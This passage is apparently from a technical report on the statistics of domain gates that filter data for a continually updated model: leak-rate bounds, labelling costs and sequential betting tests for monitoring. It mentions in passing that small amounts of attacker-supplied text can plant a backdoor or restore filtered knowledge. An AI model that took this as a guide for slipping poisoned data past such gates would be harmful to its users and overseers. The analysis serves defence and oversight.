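Lee, Lee and Lee (2025) give a stronger demonstration of this feedback in *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*. They used the adapting classifier's own confidence to decide which images were familiar. This worked well for about 300 batches, but then errors built up and both the filter and the classifier deteriorated. Using the original, frozen classifier as the filter avoided the feedback, but it rejected more than half of the familiar images because it had never adapted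 to the corruption. A running average of the adapting classifier's parameters was more stable than the adapting classifier itself, but slow to follow new conditions. Their solution combines the two, using the running average to check the adapting classifier.

A domain gate that was frozen at release could similarly reject more and more good inputs as the domain changed.

### The running example in tokens

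The language-model experiments measure data in tokens, while the running example measures it in inputs. If each input has 1,000 tokens, the strict gate's 100 leaks contain 100,000 tokens and the benchmark-like gate's 60,000 leaks contain 60 million, out of about 9.4 billion accepted tokens. The table converts the published amounts into 1,000-token leaks and shows how long a stream would have to be for each gate to let that many in, if 1% of inputs are out-of-domain.

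| Amount in the experiment | Equivalent leaks | Strict gate | Benchmark-like gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 million tokens: document-filtered model matches PubMed loss (Glarou and Jaggi) | 100 | 10 million inputs | 17,000 inputs |
| 0.42 million tokens: backdoor works (Souly and colleagues) | 420 | 42 million | 70,000 |
| 85 million tokens: filtered model matches biology loss (Shilov and colleagues) | 85,000 | 8.5 billion | 14 million |
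| 305 million tokens: filtered models still resist (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305,000 | 30.5 billion | 51 million |

The benchmark-like gate looks inadequate on all of these measures. Over 10 million inputs, it would leak about 70% as much text as the biology text that restored a filtered model's performance, and it would leak the full amount after another 4 million. The strict gate looks safe for knowledge of a broad subject, because it would take 8.5 billion inputs to leak that much. However, a service with 400 million requests a day, like Cursor's Tab, would receive that many in three weeks. Even the strict gate offers little reassurance against a narrow lesson that somebody has designed. If an attacker supplied the out-of-domain material, the equivalent of the backdoor documents would get through in 42 million inputs.

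The conversion depends on input length. Every stream in the table would be ten times shorter if each input were 10,000 tokens long, and ten times longer if each were 100 tokens.

The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Fine-tuning concentrates the text on the target subject, and a model might learn less from the same text spread over months of clean updates, especially if it forgets between leaks. But scattering and dilution barely protected the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason not to rely on that. The table also assumes that all the leaks concern one subject, as they might if the gate had a single blind spot.

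The experiments on live streams can't settle this, because image classifiers and language models learn different things from leaked data. An image classifier that trains on a picture of a house number labels the image as one of its existing classes, so it may get worse at its own task but doesn't learn to read numbers. A language model learns to predict the leaked text, so it can gain the ability that the gate was meant to prevent.

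None of these studies updated a large language model through a gate for months or years. Such a test would have to record the number and subjects of the leaks, track whether the gate's β changed as the model learned, and regularly test the model's knowledge of the excluded subjects. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently large models might learn dangerous abilities from the few samples that get through a filter. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest in any of these experiments had 13 billion, so the amounts in the table may be too high for the models that companies now update.

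## How much evidence a leak-rate estimate needs

All the leak totals so far use a known false-acceptance rate β. In practice an operator has to estimate β from tests, and long deployments need rates so low that a test of ordinary size will probably contain no false acceptances. That result only limits how large β can plausibly be, and doesn't show that β is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a gate rejects all m out-of-domain inputs in a test. If the inputs are independent, a gate with false-acceptance rate β does this with probability (1 − β)^m. Setting that probability to 5% gives the upper limit:

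(1 − β)^m = 0.05, so β = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m.

This is called the rule of three because −ln(0.05) is 2.996, or about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

The "95% confidence" in such a bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean test would have been at most 5%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains this meaning for self-driving cars. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the operator believed before the test.

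The published image sets are small by this standard. A perfect score on the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k would only show that β is below 0.46%. A perfect score on NINCO's 5,879 images would lower the bound to 0.05%, which still allows up to 51 leaks in the running example.

A gate also has to be much better than the claimed bound to be likely to pass the test. If β is 3/m, the gate has a 5% chance of making no false acceptances in the test. For a 90% chance, β has to be about 28 times lower. The operator can instead allow some false acceptances, but the bound then rises to 4.7/m after one and 6.3/m after two.

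### Labels for a leak budget

An operator who wants at most one expected leak in the running example needs a β of at most 0.001%. Showing this by the rule of three takes 300,000 out-of-domain tests without a false acceptance. If reviewers have to find those inputs in the stream, where only 1 in 100 is out-of-domain, they must label 30 million inputs, three times as many as the deployment will process.

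The base rate drops out of this result. Each input is a leak with probability πβ. If reviewers label M past inputs and find no leak, the rule of three bounds πβ at 3/M. The expected number of leaks in the next N inputs is then at most 3N/M, and keeping this below a budget of L leaks requires

M ≥ 3N/L.

A lower π makes leaks rarer but also makes out-of-domain inputs harder to find, and the two effects cancel. The table applies the formula to 10 million future inputs, assuming a reviewer takes ten seconds per label.

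| Expected leaks allowed | β needed at π = 1% | Clean out-of-domain tests | Clean labels from the stream | Reviewing time for the stream labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 300,000 | 30 million | 83,000 hours |
| 10 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 million | 8,300 hours |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 830 hours |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 83 hours |

Reviewers can skip the inputs the gate rejects, since those can't be leaks, but with the strict gate this saves only 6% of the work.

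The strict gate would probably fail the test in the third row. It leaks 100 inputs on average, so it has only a 5% chance of producing a sample with no leaks. Showing that it leaks no more than 150 would take about 1.7 million labels, and reviewers would find around 17 leaks among them.

Checking a limit on the contamination share takes far fewer labels than checking a limit on the total number of leaks. If reviewers label n accepted inputs and find no leaks, the share is below 3/n with about 95% confidence, so 3,000 labels are enough to check a limit of 0.1%, however long the deployment runs. The number of labels needed to check a limit on the total grows in proportion to the deployment's length, N.

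All of these numbers assume independent inputs. In the earlier extreme case, out-of-domain inputs arrive in groups of 1,000 near-copies that the gate accepts or rejects together. The 300,000 out-of-domain inputs among the 30 million labelled ones then form just 300 groups. A clean result therefore bounds β at only 1% rather than 0.001%, so the expected number of leaks could be as high as 1,000 instead of one.

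A leak-rate estimate also holds only if the gate and the stream stay as they were during the test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that fixing a software fault may introduce a new one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failure. A gate that scores inputs with the learner's own network changes at every update. At Cursor Tab's volume, 25 to 33 million requests arrive before the next version is ready, so nobody could finish labelling 30 million inputs while the result still applied. A frozen gate's test results remain valid for as long as the stream stays the same.

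### An older argument about rare failures

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli modelled a program's chance of failing at least once in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure on each input. The same formula gives the chance of at least one leak. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

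Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If it handles one input a month in use and ten a second in testing, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A gate can score millions of stored inputs in a short time, but a tester must also decide whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program. For a gate, this means labelling the inputs, which takes nearly all the effort, so fast scoring helps little.

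Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system and sees it run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run that long again without failure. By the same reasoning, if a gate has had no leaks in M labelled inputs, the chance of no leaks in the next N inputs is M/(M + N). After 30 million labelled inputs with no leaks, the chance of no leaks in the next 10 million is 75%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 190 million labelled inputs with no leaks.

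They concluded that very high assurance has to rest mainly on strong, well-founded beliefs held before the test. The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the confidence required and how much testing the operator can do. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini reject later readers' interpretation that the original paper set a numerical limit. A small team of reviewers can easily gather enough evidence to support a budget of 1,000 leaks, but not a budget of one.

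### Confidence from other evidence

Zhao and colleagues show how beliefs formed before a test can replace some of the testing. An assessor has to state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is already below some ambitious level ε, and the lowest rate that is physically achievable. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

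If the test is clean, the least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of clean inputs needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below p:

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

For one expected leak in 10 million inputs, p is 1 in 10 million leaks per input. Let ε be ten times lower.

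| Confidence θ before the test | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |

The saving is large, but a single leak can eliminate it. If the lowest achievable rate is one-thousandth of p and θ = 90%, finding one leak raises the requirement from 8.3 million labels to about 77 million, because a system as good as the assessor had hoped would hardly ever leak.

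It is also hard to see how a developer could justify 90% confidence. At a base rate of 1%, this ε corresponds to a β of one in a million, and the lowest β in the published image tests was 0.40%, which is 4,000 times higher. The developer could point to earlier gates that worked. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n attempts have all succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good gates would give 92%, but only if somebody had shown that each of them met the target and the new gate was similar enough to count as another attempt.

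A structural argument is an inference from the reliability of a system's parts to the reliability of the whole. If two gates were independent and each had a β of 0.3%, about 1 in 100,000 out-of-domain inputs would get past both, and 1,000 clean tests of each gate would be enough to support its β. But the assumption of independence is weak. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version of a program fails on an input, a separately written version is more likely to fail on it too. The two image gates that accepted nearly every fur seal are an example.

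A simple rule in front of the detector may justify more confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a self-driving car partly on subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional methods. A coding assistant's gate could, for instance, accept only files that compile. Engineers could check that rule thoroughly, but it would still accept a file with a contract pasted into a comment.

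### Cheaper tests

With a curated set of out-of-domain inputs, the operator doesn't have to search the stream for them. At a base rate of 1%, this reduces the number of labels needed from 30 million to 300,000. The operator also needs an upper limit on π to turn β into a number of leaks, but a rough limit takes few labels. If reviewers find 100 out-of-domain inputs among 10,000 from the stream, π is below about 1.2%.

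*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying separate bounds exaggerates the risk. If neither sample contains an event and both rates have flat priors, the product of two rule-of-three bounds is more than twice the correct 95% limit for πβ. Using a 95% bound as the best estimate carries a similar danger. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that this kind of caution can make later decisions worse. An operator who put 3/m into a cost calculation could reject far too much in-domain data.

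Coverage is a more serious problem for a curated set, because the stream may contain kinds of input the set lacks. If these make up a share w of the out-of-domain inputs and the gate accepts them all, they add w to β. To certify a β of 0.001%, an operator would have to know that fewer than 1 in 100,000 out-of-domain inputs are of an untested kind. No collection of test images can establish that, because it depends on what the stream contains. Curated sets are much better for exposing bad gates, as NINCO did with the fur seals, than for certifying a low β.

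Reviewers could instead label only the accepted inputs from the stream that score just above the threshold, where leaks are likely. With the normal scores used earlier and a threshold of 2.36, about 96% of leaks score within one point above the threshold if the out-of-domain mean is 0. Only 22% of accepted in-domain inputs fall in that band, so reviewers would find nearly all the leaks with less than a quarter of the labeling. If the out-of-domain mean is 3, the band contains only about half the leaks.

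The missing half are inputs that the gate wrongly accepts with high confidence. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, remark that it's easy to construct cases where a classifier is sure of the class of an input that belongs to none. Finding no leaks inside the band therefore gives no evidence about the inputs above it. Those make up about 73% of the stream in this example, and showing that they contain at most one expected leak takes 73% of the original 30 million labels, or 22 million. Reviewing inputs near the threshold helps to find leaks and improve the threshold, but it is a poor way to show that there are almost no leaks overall.

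### Unlabelled data

An operator can estimate how many out-of-distribution inputs the stream contains by comparing unlabelled inputs, which are easy to collect, with a clean in-domain sample. Statisticians call this mixture-proportion estimation. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove what it can establish when nothing is known about the out-of-distribution inputs.

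They start from the fact that a stream without outsiders would pass the gate as often as the clean sample does. If the gate accepts a share A of the stream and a share a of in-domain inputs, any shortfall must come from outsiders, and

π ≥ 1 − A/a.

Substituting A = πβ + (1 − π)a turns the right side into π(1 − β/a). This is 0.999% with the strict gate, very close to the true 1%, but only 0.37% with the benchmark-like gate. Accepted outsiders make the stream appear to contain fewer outsiders than it does, so the estimate is least accurate for the gates that leak most.

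Blanchard and colleagues show that trying many different classifiers can improve this lower bound, and that it converges to the smallest share of outsiders that could explain the data. They also prove that no useful upper bound holds for every possible kind of outsider, because outsiders can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from in-domain inputs. The one exception is when the set of possible inputs is finite, which probably helps little with images or text, where the possible inputs vastly outnumber any sample. Unlabelled data can therefore establish a minimum share of outsiders in a stream, but an operator with a leak budget needs a maximum.

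Estimating π itself requires a further assumption, usually irreducibility, which means that the out-of-domain distribution doesn't contain the in-domain distribution as a component. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains how this assumption identifies π. Where out-of-domain inputs are vanishingly rare, the stream's density is 1 − π times the clean sample's, so the lowest ratio of the two densities gives 1 − π. But *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even under irreducibility. The proof that there is no general upper bound also assumes irreducibility.

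Liu and colleagues show that an operator who knows an upper limit on π, for example from a labelled sample, can control β without labelling any outsiders. They estimate the distribution of out-of-domain scores by subtracting the in-domain distribution, weighted by 1 − π, from the stream's distribution, and they use that estimate to choose the threshold. Their guarantee needs a sample size proportional to 1/(ε²π²), where ε is the part of β set aside for sampling error. At π = 1% and 95% confidence, keeping β below 0.1% takes at least 87 billion inputs in the clean sample and as many from the stream. Labelling needs far fewer inputs, since 300,000 clean labels from the stream support the same claim.

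### When the reviewers are wrong

This section has so far assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend conservative Bayesian inference to records that count a classifier's failures without distinguishing false alarms from misses. They find that such records can make a system look dangerously more reliable than it is, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A gate's log should therefore record leaks and false rejections separately. Their model leaves out wrong labels, which may be the larger problem for rare leaks.

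Suppose reviewers label everything that the strict gate accepts and mistake 0.1% of in-domain inputs for out-of-domain ones. They will report about 9,400 false leaks and the 100 real ones. The reported share of leaks is then 0.101%, compared with 0.100% for a gate that never leaks. To tell the two gates apart by subtracting the expected false reports, the operator would have to know the reviewers' error rate to within about 1% of its value. Measuring it that precisely would take around 10,000 known mistakes, and so about 10 million inputs known for certain to be in-domain.

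A second review of the reported leaks takes much less work. If another reviewer checks all 9,500 and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, only about nine false reports remain. The reviewers' mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because both are likely to misjudge the same difficult inputs, just as two programs tend to fail on the same ones.

Rechecking the reports can't find leaks that the first reviewer mistook for in-domain inputs. If reviewers miss a share f of leaks, a sample of M inputs in which they find none bounds the leak rate at 3/((1 − f)M) instead of 3/M. Reaching the same bound then takes twice as many labels if they miss half the leaks, and ten times as many if they miss 90%.

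This share could be high, because inputs that the gate wrongly accepted as in-domain may also look in-domain to a person. Human checkers had wrongly passed every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k, so they would have reported none of the leaks among them. But the images were selected because checkers had got them wrong, so they can't be used to estimate f. An operator could estimate f by mixing known outsiders into the reviewers' queue, but outsiders that somebody has already recognised are likely to be easier to spot than the ones reviewers miss.

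## Sequential tests that watch the leak while the system runs

An operator who can't label enough inputs to certify a gate before release can keep labelling a few while it runs. Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of the inputs the gate accepts, and the operator wants to know whether the contamination share c rises above 0.1%. In the running example, the reviewers would label about 94,000 inputs, which would take about 260 hours at ten seconds each. The operator also needs a rule for deciding when the reviewers have found too many leaks, and an ordinary statistical test is a poor choice for this.

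### Why daily checks cause false alarms

An ordinary test's false-alarm rate, such as 5%, applies to a single look at a sample whose size the operator chose beforehand. An operator who runs a new test on each day's labels has a 5% chance of a false alarm every day, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days. The chance rises more slowly if the operator tests all the labels collected so far, because each day's sample includes the previous day's, but it still rises towards 100%.

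In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrate the problem with a simulated coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They calculated a standard lower bound on the probability of heads, which should exceed the true value in at most 10% of samples. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, at any sample size. But when they checked it repeatedly as the tosses came in, the share of sequences with at least one error quickly passed 10%.

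The obvious fix is to divide the permitted error among the checks, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, which leaves only 0.005% for the tenth. In the same simulation, the resulting bound stopped getting tighter as data accumulated. A slower division, in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th check, gave a better bound, but it was still looser than one based on betting at every sample size.

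### A bet against the limit

Imagine a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the contamination share is above a limit q. For each reviewed input, let X be 1 if it is a leak and 0 if it isn't. Before the reviewer gives the answer, the bettor chooses a stake b between 0 and 1/q. The answer then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + b(X − q).

A leak increases the wealth a lot, and a clean input reduces it slightly. If c is at most q, the multiplier averages 1 + b(c − q), which is at most 1, so no choice of stakes increases the wealth on average. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability the operator will tolerate, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5%.

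Ville's inequality guarantees that if c never exceeds q, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. The average final wealth can't exceed 1, and every run that reaches the threshold ends with at least 1/α, so at most a fraction α of runs can reach it. This bound doesn't depend on the number of checks, so the operator can check the wealth after every label and stop at any time. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

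If the true share is c, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest is b = (c − q) / (q(1 − q)). With this stake, a leak multiplies the wealth by c/q and a clean input multiplies it by (1 − c)/(1 − q). The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of

c ln(c/q) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − q)]

per reviewed input. For the benchmark-like gate, c is 0.63%. With q = 0.1%, each leak multiplies the wealth by 6.3, each clean input costs about 0.5% of it, and the average growth is 0.0063. Since ln 20 is about 3, the alarm takes about 475 reviewed inputs. If reviewers check 1% of accepted inputs, about 47,500 have passed by then, including 300 leaks.

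This estimate is a little optimistic because the wealth rises in large jumps and usually overshoots 20. The true average is about 580 reviewed inputs. The number also varies widely between runs, and about one run in ten needs more than 1,300 reviewed inputs, by which time over 800 leaks have entered.

The table repeats the simple estimate for other true shares, using the best stake for each.

| True share | Reviewed inputs before the alarm | Accepted inputs by then | Leaks by then |
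|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 27,700 | 2.8 million | 4,100 |
| 0.2% | 7,700 | 770,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.4% | 1,200 | 120,000 | 470 |
| 0.63% | 475 | 47,500 | 300 |

A gate slightly over the limit lets in more leaks before the alarm than one far over it, because a small excess takes much longer to detect. A gate that stays just under the limit gives no cause for an alarm, but at a share of 0.09% it would still let in about 8,500 leaks over the run.

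A stricter limit doesn't reduce the number of leaks before the alarm if the true share exceeds the limit by the same factor. A budget of 100 leaks in the running example corresponds to a share of about 0.001%. If the true share were 6.3 times that, the alarm would come after about 47,500 reviewed inputs, half of all the labels in the run, and 300 leaks would again have entered. The test limits how long an excess goes unnoticed but can't prevent one, so the operator would learn of the problem only after reaching three times the budget. Reviewing 10% of accepted inputs instead of 1% would cut the 300 leaks to about 30, but would require ten times as many labels for as long as the system runs.

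On a busy service, the reviewers' speed matters more than the sample size. One reviewer needs 79 minutes to label 475 inputs. A service with Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day would receive 22 million in that time. If 1% of those requests were out-of-domain, the benchmark-like gate would wrongly accept about 130,000.

### Unknown shares and late failures

The operator doesn't know the true share when choosing the stake, and a poor guess can ruin the test. The best stake for a share of 0.63% makes money only if the true share is above about 0.29%, so a test using that stake may never detect a share of 0.2%. The operator can avoid this by dividing the initial money among several stakes and adding up the results. With ten stakes, the best one has to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 840 reviewed inputs instead of 475.

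Betting against every possible limit gives a confidence bound. A limit is too low to be plausible once its bettor's wealth has reached 20, and the lowest remaining limit is a lower bound on c that holds at all times with 95% probability. For an upper bound, the bettor takes the other side and multiplies the wealth by 1 + b(q − X). With the largest possible stake, the wealth reaches 20 after about 3/q clean inputs, which is the rule of three, but the first leak reduces it to zero. With half that stake, reaching 20 takes about 6/q clean inputs, but a leak only halves the wealth, so the test can continue.

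Another problem is that a long clean period delays detection of a later leak. Suppose the gate is strict for the first 10,000 reviewed inputs and then deteriorates until c is 0.63%. A bettor using the best stake for 0.63% loses 0.5% of their wealth on each clean input, so they have almost nothing left by then. Reaching 20 from there takes about 8,900 more reviewed inputs, 19 times as many as a new bettor would need.

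The remedy is to start a new bettor at every reviewed input and raise the alarm when any of them reaches the target. This gives only the weaker guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α, a result by Lorden that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite. With α = 5% that average could be as short as 20 reviewed inputs, so the target has to be much higher than 20. A target of 94,000 would keep the average at least as long as the whole running example. Detecting a share of 0.63% then takes about 1,800 reviewed inputs, by which time about 1,100 leaks have entered.

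Both versions assume that the next reviewed input has a probability of at most q of being a leak, whatever came before. Clusters of similar inputs violate this assumption. If a gate wrongly accepts 1,000 near-copies in a row, about ten reach the reviewers, and seven are enough to reach even the higher target. The alarm would therefore come after about 700 copies, even if the share of leaks over the whole run were only 0.01%. This is a false alarm by the overall share, but an operator whose learner has a short memory would want it. For an operator who cares only about the running average, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another kind of anytime-valid bound, which allows the average to drift.

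### Letting reviewers set the threshold

These tests leave the gate's threshold λ alone. Vishwakarma and colleagues use the labels to choose it, with the aim of keeping the false-acceptance rate β below a limit at all times. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The threshold starts at its maximum, so the gate accepts nothing and a human expert labels every input.
2. Once the threshold is lower, the expert still labels every rejected input. The expert also labels each accepted input with probability p, which was 20% in their experiments.
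3. For every candidate threshold, the system estimates β from the known out-of-domain inputs. It gives each one found among the accepted inputs a weight of 1/p.
4. It adds a safety margin to each estimate.
5. It chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, and repeats the process with the next input.

The weights correct for the accepted outsiders that nobody reviews. Suppose the gate has rejected 90 outsiders and accepted 10. At p = 20%, the expert sees about two of the accepted ones. A plain count would put β at 2 in 92, or 2.2%. Weighting each of the two by five gives 10 in 100, or 10%, which is correct.

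The margin has to hold at every moment and for every candidate threshold. For N known outsiders and L candidate thresholds, it is

√{ (3k/N) · [2 ln ln(3kN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] },

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Continuous checking adds the ln ln term, which is cheap, since ln ln N rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 as N goes from a thousand to a million. Checking many thresholds adds the term with L. The factor k equals 1 while the expert labels everything, and increases when some outsiders carry large weights. At a β of 5%, cutting p from 20% to 1% would raise k from about 1.25 to about 6.3, so the system would need roughly five times as many known outsiders for the same margin.

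Ordinary confidence bounds don't apply here, because earlier labels determine the threshold and the threshold determines which inputs the expert sees next. Vishwakarma and colleagues show that the errors in the estimate still form a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. They use this to prove that, after an initial number of outsiders, β stays within the limit at all later times with probability at least 1 − δ. The threshold approaches its ideal value from above, so any error in it makes the gate reject too many inputs.

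### The wait before the gate opens

At first the margin alone exceeds the limit, so the gate can't accept anything. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured how long this lasted on simulated scores with a limit of 5%. They also measured how long β took to come within one percentage point of the limit, where the gate accepts nearly as many in-domain inputs as it safely can.

| Base rate π | Inputs before the gate opens | Inputs until β is within one point of the limit |
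|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

The wait multiplied by the base rate is about 354 in every row, because the margin depends on the number of known outsiders. The gate opens after about 354 of them, which takes about 354/π inputs at a base rate of π. At a base rate of 1%, the wait would be about 35,400 inputs, or 98 hours of labelling. The second column is much less regular. At a 20% base rate, the standard deviation over ten runs was almost as large as the average.

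These waits are shorter than the proof supports, because Vishwakarma and colleagues replaced the constants in the margin with smaller ones tuned on simulated coin tosses. With the original constants, the gate would need about 16,600 known outsiders instead of 354, given 1,000 candidate thresholds and their δ of 20%.

Stricter limits require many more outsiders. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the number of outsiders needed grows with the inverse square of the limit. A limit of 0.1%, the strict gate's β, is 50 times lower than 5% and would require about 2,500 times as many outsiders. At a base rate of 1%, that means nearly 90 million inputs, so the running example's stream would end long before the gate opened.

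Much of this wait arises because the margin does not get tighter when β is close to zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that bounds that adapt to the variance of the data can be much tighter in this case. With the largest stake, a betting test can reject a β of 0.1% after about 3,000 outsiders if none scores above the threshold. Dividing the 5% error among 1,000 candidate thresholds raises this to about 9,900 outsiders, or roughly a million inputs if 1% of inputs are outsiders. Labeling all of those inputs would still take experts a long time, but they make up a tenth of the stream, whereas the original margin requires nine times the stream's length.

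Meeting a 5% limit would also do little for confinement, because it would still allow 5,000 leaks among the running example's 100,000 out-of-domain inputs. Reviewing a fifth of the accepted inputs would take about 1.9 million labels, in addition to a label for every rejected input.

### When new kinds of outsider arrive

The guarantee assumes that out-of-domain inputs keep coming from one distribution. A change in the base rate or in the in-domain inputs doesn't alter β, but a new kind of out-of-domain input can. In one simulation, Vishwakarma and colleagues raised the mean score of out-of-domain inputs from −6 to −5 (standard deviation 4) after 50,000 inputs. A threshold that accepted 5% of the old out-of-domain inputs would accept about 8% of the new ones. The old labels remain in the estimate and pull it down, which hides the change.

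Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also tried using only a window of the most recent outsiders. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds the limit, the system flags a change in the outsiders. It can then discard its old labels and return the threshold to the maximum, so the gate accepts nothing until the system has enough new labels. A window of 5,000 outsiders detected the change early, but was too small for the threshold to get close to its best value afterwards. A window of 10,000 was a better compromise. With any window, β exceeds the limit for a while before the system detects the change.

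*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the procedure by improving the score as well as the threshold. Whenever the expert has found enough new outsiders, the system trains a small network to separate them from stored in-domain examples. It discards the threshold that this training produces and calculates a safe one using the margin. The new score replaces the old one only if it accepts clearly more of the stored in-domain examples.

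With CIFAR-10 as the domain and a limit of 5%, β stayed within the limit as long as the outsiders didn't change. When the starting score was a common confidence measure, the system's final in-domain acceptance rate was more than 40% higher than with the original score and an adaptive threshold. An ordinary classifier that Yamada and colleagues trained on the labels exceeded the limit, so a better score alone isn't enough to keep β within it.

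Simulations with different settings fit the inverse-square rule. At a 20% base rate, the gate opened after 2,534 inputs with a limit of 5% and after 66,004 with a limit of 1%, which is 26 times as long. After 100,000 inputs, the gate with the 1% limit accepted only 50% of in-domain inputs, while the best threshold would have accepted 71%. Raising the review probability p from 5% to 40% had little effect on β or the acceptance rate, but it increased the number of labels from about 36,000 to 60,000.

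Yamada and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their proof covers a more careful version of the system than the one they tested. The careful version sets each new score's threshold using only labels collected after that score was trained, and keeps the old score in use until it has enough of them. The tested system reused training labels to set thresholds and had tuned constants. It also exceeded the limit after a switch to outsiders that were harder to recognise. At first it did so by more than a system with a fixed score, because its score had specialised in the old outsiders. The authors also assume that the experts make no mistakes. If the experts miss leaks, the system could lower the threshold too far.

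The careful version better fits a gate that scores inputs with the learner's own network, because every update to the learner changes how the gate scores inputs. The operator could keep a frozen copy of the old network as the gate while reviewers collect labels for the new one. With a base rate of 1% and a limit of 5%, each replacement would take at least tens of thousands of inputs.

### Monitoring with fewer labels

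Labelling every rejected input is too expensive for many services. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs labels for only some inputs, and the labels can arrive late. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the deployed model's error rate exceeds an upper bound from before release by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless changes don't trigger it. They tested several distortions of handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten percentage points, and only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically consistently raised the error rate enough to cause an alarm.

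A learner's accuracy is a poor sign of leaks, so the operator should instead count each leak as an error. The error rate among accepted inputs is then the contamination share, which the test can compare with a fixed limit.

Other methods bet on how unusual the inputs are. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on conformal p-values, which rank how unusual a new example is among a set of calibration examples. If the new examples are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each p-value p, a bettor multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), using a positive ε to bet on high values and a negative ε to bet on low ones. The wealth tends to grow only if the p-values stop being evenly spread, and Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

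WATCH runs two such tests, one that uses only the inputs and one that also uses labels. When the input test detects a change, the labelled test gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, and raises an alarm only if the model's predictions still look wrong after this adjustment. An alarm from the labelled test alone suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

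On three tabular datasets with a harmful change, this method needed an average of 116 to 190 labelled examples to raise an alarm, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537 to 803. Both were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. When Prinster and colleagues instead set the average time to a false alarm at 20,000 examples, the difference was much smaller, at 102 to 156 examples against 111 to 193, and the two methods did equally well on one dataset.

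The version without labels cannot detect leaks that enter at a constant rate from the start if the calibration set contains the same share of them, because nothing changes. It can also react to unusual inputs that are in-domain. Since it needs no labels, an operator could use it to decide when to review more inputs, for example by raising the reviewed share from 1% to 10% until the betting test shows whether leaks are the cause. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) also addresses monitoring when no labels arrive.

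Prinster and colleagues also found that earlier versions of their main theorem for WATCH were false without an extra condition. Under this condition, a new example may depend on which examples came before it but not on their order. The tests in their experiments meet this condition. A data stream that the model influences might not, because users respond to the latest version of the model, which can depend on the order of its training data.

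### What to do after an alarm

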